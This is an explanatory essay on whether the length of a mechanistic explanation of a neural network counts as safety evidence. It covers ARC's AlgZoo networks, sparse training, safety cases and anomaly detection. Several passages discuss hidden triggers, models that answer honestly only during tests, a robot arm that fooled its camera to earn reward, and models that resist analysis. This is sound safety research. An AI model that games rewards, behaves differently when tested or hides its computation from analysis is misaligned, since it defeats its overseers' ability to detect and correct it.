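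## Does a long or missing explanation mean a model is dangerous?

Under the other half of the proposal, people should trust a model less when its explanation is long or when nobody has found one. Every large language model would fail that test today. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of simple maths problems generated at random. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 on them and count the right answers, but nobody can predict the success rate by analysing how the model works.

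A missing explanation is evidence of danger only if dangerous models are more likely than harmless ones to lack an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks that are about as harmless as a network can be. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights each and were trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

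### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on the networks for this task. Each reads a list one number at a time and keeps a running record in a few neurons. When it reads a number x, it computes

new record = ReLU(A × old record + b × x),

where A and b are tables of weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. After the last number, another table of weights converts the record into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

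| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC's handmade version finds it by subtraction. After it has read x₀ and x₁, its two neurons contain

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

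For the list 3, 5, these are 2 and 0, so the first position gets the higher score. One line is enough to explain this network.

The trained network with ten weights takes longer to explain because its weights are slightly uneven. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, but a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two regions contain the lists whose numbers are close together, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal. They match to within about one part in 2,000, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

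ARC's explanation comes to about 40 bits under surprise accounting. The signs and rough sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, the comparisons in the first four regions 4, and the two near-matches 22. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the amount of selection that training did, so it counts the network as fully understood.

Checking every region soon becomes impractical. The documentation for *candle-mi*, a software toolkit that can analyse these networks, gives the maximum number of regions as 2 to the power of (the number of neurons × the list length). The maximum is 16 for the smallest network and 4,096 for the one with 32 weights. For the larger network, ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions with one calculation. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was about as good as one from running the network on random lists for the same computing time. ARC is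 less sure that this amounts to a full understanding.

### Stuck at 432 weights

The network for lists of ten could have up to 2¹⁶⁰ regions, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions instead. Neuron 2 contains the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far. When the network reads 3, 5, 2, neuron 2 goes through 0, 3, 5 and neuron 4 through 3, 2, 0, so the sum goes through 3, 5, 5.

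Neurons 1 and 6 do something similar but leave out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, the maximum is still 9 without the 3 or the 7, but without the 9 it falls to 7, the second-largest number.

ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. This network is more accurate than the trained one and its method is easier to describe, but it needs 22 neurons and therefore 726 weights. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of the handmade one. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the handmade version. It has described five of the 16, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons with more complex functions.

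ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling could with the same computing time. One estimate could be close by luck, so the method also has to work on average across copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would consider success on most of the larger networks in the collection a major research breakthrough.

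Readers of *AlgZoo* have made some progress. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron sharply lowers accuracy. In Keane's account, the network's record moves along a spiral as it reads, and the angle indicates a number's position. A shift about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

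Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deriving the patterns from the weights, not just observing them. Keane then found a way to replace much of the calculation with one table of numbers for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. A list of ten has 90 such pairs, so the explanation is still long, and nobody in the exchange has produced the estimate.

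### How much should this lower trust?

Hidden misconduct could not have caused any of these difficulties, since the network only picks a position in a list. If harmless networks with a few hundred weights usually lack a full explanation, so do harmless models with billions. Suppose 99% of safe large models and 100% of unsafe ones lack a full explanation. If the odds that a model is safe start at 4 to 1, learning that it lacks one lowers them only to 3.96 to 1.

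ARC's standard is demanding, and more networks would have an explanation under a looser one. But those explanations could omit more of what a network does, including rare behaviour, so a looser standard would not necessarily separate safe models from unsafe ones any better.

A missing explanation is still a serious problem. Christiano believes the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem, because without an explanation nobody can tell which new inputs will make a model fail, or see from its activations that something has gone wrong. This is a good reason to be cautious about a model whose good behaviour nobody can explain. However, it applies to every current large model, so it doesn't help identify the dangerous ones.

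### Harmless reasons for a long explanation

Some tasks require a long explanation because they depend on facts that follow no rule. Suppose a model has memorised 10,000 seven-digit phone numbers chosen at random. Each number takes about 23 bits to write down, and almost no such list can be made much shorter, so an explanation of all the model's answers needs roughly 230,000 bits. A 200-bit trigger for bad behaviour would add less than 0.1% to the explanation's length.

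In other cases the task is simple but the network spreads the work over many parts. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained to add two-digit numbers. It gave correct sums but scattered information about each digit across every position in the text, which made its method extremely hard to follow. Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of how tidily the network computes them.

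A network may also never have learned the short rule that people expect to find. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer that Stephen Casper released as a puzzle. The solvers worked out how the network labelled its inputs but could not recover the rule behind its training labels. They argued that the network had not learned that rule, so studying the network could not reveal it.

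Finally, a model may have a short explanation that no one has found yet. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method for rewriting trained transformers as programs in a language designed to mirror their operations. It worked on small networks that had learned simple tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than those in training. Before this work, the same networks would have seemed to have no short explanation. The result shows that a readable program can go unnoticed in a network's weights, though it doesn't show that large language models also contain short programs.

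A model with many weights doesn't necessarily need a long explanation either. An untrained network with random weights takes a huge number of bits to write down, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that its estimation method needs no explanation for such a network, because the network has no learned structure to point out.

### Why the shortest explanation stays unknown

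The length of any explanation is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. If researchers have a 5,000-bit explanation, a 500-bit one may exist, and no general method can rule that out.

No program can calculate the length of every string's shortest description, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Suppose one existed. Another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description has at least a million bits. If the two programs together took up 50,000 bits, they would be a 50,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits. If they were longer, a target larger than a million would produce the same contradiction.

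Model circuits avoid this contradiction because a network has finitely many components, so researchers could in principle test every subset. But the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Draye and colleagues therefore rank the components by how much each matters individually and add them in that order until the circuit accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. This method could miss a smaller circuit, for instance if two components matter only in combination.

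The length of the best known explanation depends on both the model and how hard people have looked. A new idea can shorten it even if the model hasn't changed. A rule that penalised long explanations would favour models similar to ones researchers have already studied, and a developer could improve a model's score by hiring more interpretability researchers.

### Training models to be easier to explain

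Developers can also try to shorten explanations by changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a set standard while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. They also removed a circuit's few parts and left the rest of the model intact, which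 severely reduced performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the closing mark belongs.

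The 16-fold figure compares two upper bounds, because Gao and colleagues' search often left in parts that a circuit didn't need. They removed these by hand in the circuits they studied closely. If the search works less well on ordinary models, where more parts share each job, some of the difference may come from the search. The saving in bits may also be smaller than 16-fold, because identifying a connection takes more bits in a larger network. If an ordinary model had 10 million weights and a sparse one had a billion, identifying a connection would take about 23 bits in the first and 30 in the second. A circuit with 16 times fewer connections would then have a description about 12 times shorter, which is still a large saving.

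Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose the three circuits they explained in detail because those circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

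Draye and colleagues avoid most of this drawback by starting with a trained model and making only its attention sparse. They add a gate between each pair of positions in a text that opens or closes depending on what the two positions contain. They then train the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error near a target.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
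| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Prediction error after | 3.50 | 2.29 |

These increases in error mean the models typically give the correct next token about 2% and 5% less probability than before. On standard benchmarks, the sparse OLMo did about as well as the original. Across several tasks, circuits in the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions. For example, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from an earlier string, while the sparse version needed 9. The MLP layers remain as dense as before.

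### Shorter explanations of the same behaviour

Making a model easier to explain doesn't by itself change its goals or behaviour. Draye and colleagues trained their sparse models to keep the original model's predictions, so any harmful behaviour in those predictions would probably survive. If developers trained an honest model and a deceptive one this way, both might end up with a 9-head circuit for copying letters, and developers couldn't tell the models apart by the circuit's size.

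A short explanation can also describe a faulty method. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits, with only 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the result is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They also got it to add an extra bracket by putting a stray one in an earlier comment. The short explanation made the fault easy to find, but finding it did not repair the model.

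A small circuit for one task also doesn't account for everything else its components do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers 9 of them.

The two kinds of sparsity might affect a hidden trigger differently. Draye and colleagues' penalty counts the gates that open on the training texts, so a gate that opens only for a trigger absent from those texts would add nothing to the penalty. A limit on the number of non-zero weights includes the trigger's weights even when the trigger never fires, so training might reuse them for something that improves the model's predictions. Neither group tested this on a model with a known trigger.

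## How could explanation length be used in a safety case?

A developer deciding whether to release a model can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

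*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. The objective must be an outcome, such as a low enough risk of serious harm, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, so explanation length can only be part of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists explanations of a model's mechanisms as one type of evidence, alongside behavioural tests, comparisons with other systems, formal methods and records of real use.

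The developer still has to argue that a model with a short explanation is less likely to cause harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument linking that evidence to the claim. A safety case that reported a 500-bit explanation and concluded that the model was safe would have the same gap.

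They also object to safety cases that developers write only once a model is finished. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design process, not just because the aircraft passed tests. By that standard, measuring an explanation's length just before release is too late. Measuring it during training would be more useful but would tempt developers to train for a better score.

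### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so a randomly chosen model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Researchers find a short explanation for 60% of the safe models and 50% of the unsafe ones, then test those explanations. All of the safe models' explanations pass, but only 5% of the unsafe models have a short explanation that passes.

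| | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| No short explanation found | 360 | 50 | 12.2% |
| Short explanation found | 540 | 50 | 8.5% |
| Short explanation found and passes the tests | 540 | 5 | 0.9% |

Finding a short explanation lowers the risk only to about 8.5%, because the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. With the tests, the ratio is 60/5, or 12, and the risk falls to about 0.9%.

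Almost all of that reduction comes from the tests. If researchers dropped the length requirement and the tests worked equally well on long explanations, 900 safe models and 10 unsafe ones would pass, and the risk would be 1.1%. Also requiring a short explanation lowers the risk by another 0.2 percentage points and rejects 360 safe models.

The example also makes favorable assumptions about the tests. If half of the safe models' short explanations failed, a model that passed would have a 1.8% chance of being unsafe. The 5% figure would also be hard to establish. Researchers could build unsafe models on purpose and count how many passed, but they would need to test 59, with none passing, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. These models may also be easier to catch than models that became unsafe in ordinary training. If one failure could be catastrophic, even a 0.9% chance that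 the model is unsafe is probably too high.

### Tests that an unsafe model would probably fail

One test is how much of the model the explanation covers. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, although there could be one in the other 70%. Suppose the unsafe models in the example are all deceptive, the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and researchers always find it if it is in the part they examine. Then 70% of the unsafe models would still pass, and passing would lower the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to only 7.2%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which components they searched, instead of reporting that no such circuit exists.

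Researchers can also use the explanation to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, including inputs a separate team chose to make the predictions fail. Another test is to remove the parts of the model that are in the explanation. If the behaviour continues, the model has a backup route that is missing from the explanation. When the explanation comes from a replacement model, researchers have to run these tests on the original, since the two may work differently.

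Researchers could test whether their method can detect hidden triggers by asking another team to plant one in a copy of the model. If the method produces the same short explanation for the copy as for the original, that explanation is no evidence that the original lacks triggers of that kind.

Someone also has to decide whether what a short explanation leaves out matters. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that developers identify the simplifications in a safety case and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, an explanation that goes wrong on very long lists may be true enough for a tool that suggests code to a programmer, but not for a model that writes a robot's control software unsupervised.

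Barrett and colleagues would also test the person who makes the decision. That person should be able to explain the safety case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it, and should list whatever they don't understand. The tests were devised for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and haven't yet been tried on anyone. A short explanation may be most useful here, because nobody can challenge or revise an explanation that is too long to follow.

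### Simplicity as one virtue among several

*Evaluating Explanations* offers a way to judge explanations by more than their length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the properties that make an explanation good under four accounts from the philosophy of science. They treat these "explanatory virtues" as signs that an explanation is true. An explanation of a neural network qualifies only if it is about the model itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces causes step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Among explanations that qualify, the most important virtues are simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness.

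Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation refers to, its description length, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where the accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data it was fitted to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to exclude explanations that people can rescue with a new exception whenever a prediction fails. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they wrote it.

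Of the three, only fruitfulness helps with a hidden trigger. As with minimum description length, leaving out a trigger that has never fired makes an explanation simpler without lowering its accuracy. The full explanation is therefore not the simplest, and it isn't hard to vary either if the omission counts as a small edit. The full explanation is more fruitful than the shortened one only on data in which the trigger fires.

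Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that current methods for finding model circuits take moderate account of simplicity and little account of fruitfulness. A safety case should give more weight to fruitfulness than to simplicity. Their framework also supports only the claim that we understand the model, since all the virtues it lists are reasons to believe an explanation, not to trust the model.

Another position is that people should trust an interpretability tool less the more complex it is. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for example, one language model describes another model's activations in English, and a third model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. The description can be short and easy to read, but the tool is about as hard to understand as the model it describes. Anthropic found that the tool made things up between 35% and 75% of the time. Counting only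 the bits in the description would therefore greatly understate how much a reader has to take on trust.

Complexity is only a stand-in for how well people have checked a tool, though. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, a very complex model that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. Simple tools can also mislead. Someone read a small transformer's weights directly and concluded that it had learned the grammar of quotation marks and brackets, but a few test sentences suggested that it had learned neither. Still, there is no equivalent of a laboratory measurement for whether a large model is deceptive, so a tool's complexity is a sensible reason for caution when it is used to answer that question.

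### Do people trust short explanations too much?

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students whether one disease had caused both of an alien's symptoms or two diseases had caused one each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Other students learned that 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had that disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien was about ten times as likely to have both common diseases as to have the rare one, but over a third of these students still chose the rare one. Across all the frequencies in this experiment, students treated the simpler explanation as about four times likelier than it was, given the frequencies.

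A safety reviewer might have to choose between "the model answers honestly" and "the model has worked out that this is a test and answers honestly during tests". Someone with the students' bias would accept the first, simpler explanation too readily. Lombrozo measured complexity in causes rather than bits, though, and used medical problems on an invented planet, which differ greatly from a safety review. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* notes that people have sometimes found complex explanations more satisfying in more natural settings. Lombrozo also found that people could overcome the preference for simplicity when the probabilities clearly favoured the complex explanation, which is a good reason to put explicit probabilities in a safety case.

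Long explanations can produce unearned trust too. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. That rule explains the model completely, but none of the 83 participants saw it. One group saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. All of the information was correct, but none of it showed how the model decided.

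The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. No participant fully identified the rule. The short explanation would have exposed the problem, and the extra detail helped to hide it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found a similar pattern with five tools for explaining biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias.

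Explanations that are easier to understand are easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people overrelied on an AI more often when its explanations were harder to understand, and attributed this to the effort of checking them.

Even a clear view of how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden, but every version made the same predictions. People who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than the others did.

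People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual. The formula had apparently distracted people from the apartments. A safety case should therefore point out unusual cases separately, even if its explanation is clear.

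The safety case should also include the best reasons to doubt the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science problems with answers from an AI, half of them wrong. Without an explanation, people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised this to about 58%, while arguments on both sides lowered it to about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

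### Checking whether the explanation still applies

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model's new output has the same explanation as its past good behaviour, so it uses the explanation's content rather than its length. Neyman (2023), a researcher at ARC, introduces the method in *Heuristic Arguments* with the example of a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera might solve the problem for this robot, but a more capable AI could learn to fool both cameras.

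The method starts with a set of inputs on which the model does exactly what its developers want. Researchers try to explain why the model earns a high reward on those inputs, using features of its activations. When the model earns a high reward on a new input, they check whether the same features predict that reward. If they do, the model is probably succeeding for the usual reason. If not, the researchers flag the output for investigation.

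For the robot, a suitable explanation might be "the fingers close around the ball, so the camera shows the ball in the hand". This doesn't account for a high reward when the arm is only blocking the view, so researchers would flag that case. A shorter explanation, "the camera shows the hand over the ball", fits both cases, so researchers using it would miss the trick. An explanation can therefore be too short for anomaly detection, even if it predicts the reward correctly every time.

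Looking for unusual activations would be simpler, but Neyman gives two reasons why it may fail. First, it treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect behaviour much more than others. Second, the warning sign may be a combination of values that are ordinary individually. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always 1. A new input gives 1, 1 and −1. Each value and each pair of values is common, but the product of all three is −1, which never occurs on trusted inputs. An explanation that included the product would reveal the difference.

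The method depends on the trusted inputs. If the model is already cheating on some of them, the explanation will include the cheating, and researchers won't flag it later. Finding the explanation is also an unsolved problem for large models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal features without a full explanation. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may already be useful when the stakes are low, but probably needs further advances before anyone relies on it when they are high.

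False alarms could be a problem even for a good detector. If one output in 100,000 is anomalous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs, people will have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms for every real anomaly.

### What happens when developers aim for a good score

If a short explanation helps a model get released, developers have a reason to produce one. In the invented example, suppose a developer makes five versions of a model, either all safe or all unsafe, and picks one with a short explanation. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one has a short explanation is 99% if they are safe and 97% if they are unsafe. Finding one therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.8%.

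Repeated attempts also weaken the tests. A single unsafe version has a 5% chance of having a short explanation that passes, but with five unsafe versions, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The risk after passing rises from 0.9% to 2.5%. A safety case should therefore state how many versions the developer tried and how many explanations of each.

Training a model to have a short explanation can weaken the evidence further. If training gave 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones a short explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 1. Training might remove harmful machinery, but it might also move it somewhere the score doesn't count. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to resist analysis by spreading a computation over many components or hiding information in tangled representations.

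Penalising bad behaviour carries a similar risk. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that evidence from the last few years makes it seem more likely that models will try harder to avoid the penalty. Sparse training can still make models easier to study, but it tends to shrink their circuits whatever their goals are.

Developers could train on one measure of length and keep another for the safety case, much as teachers keep exam questions separate from practice questions. This works only if the second measure can detect what the first misses. If neither measure counts a trigger that never fires, training can improve both scores while leaving the trigger in place.

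ARC's plan to train models on estimates from their explanations faces the same difficulty, because the explanations would have to stay accurate while training pushed the model to score well on those estimates. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
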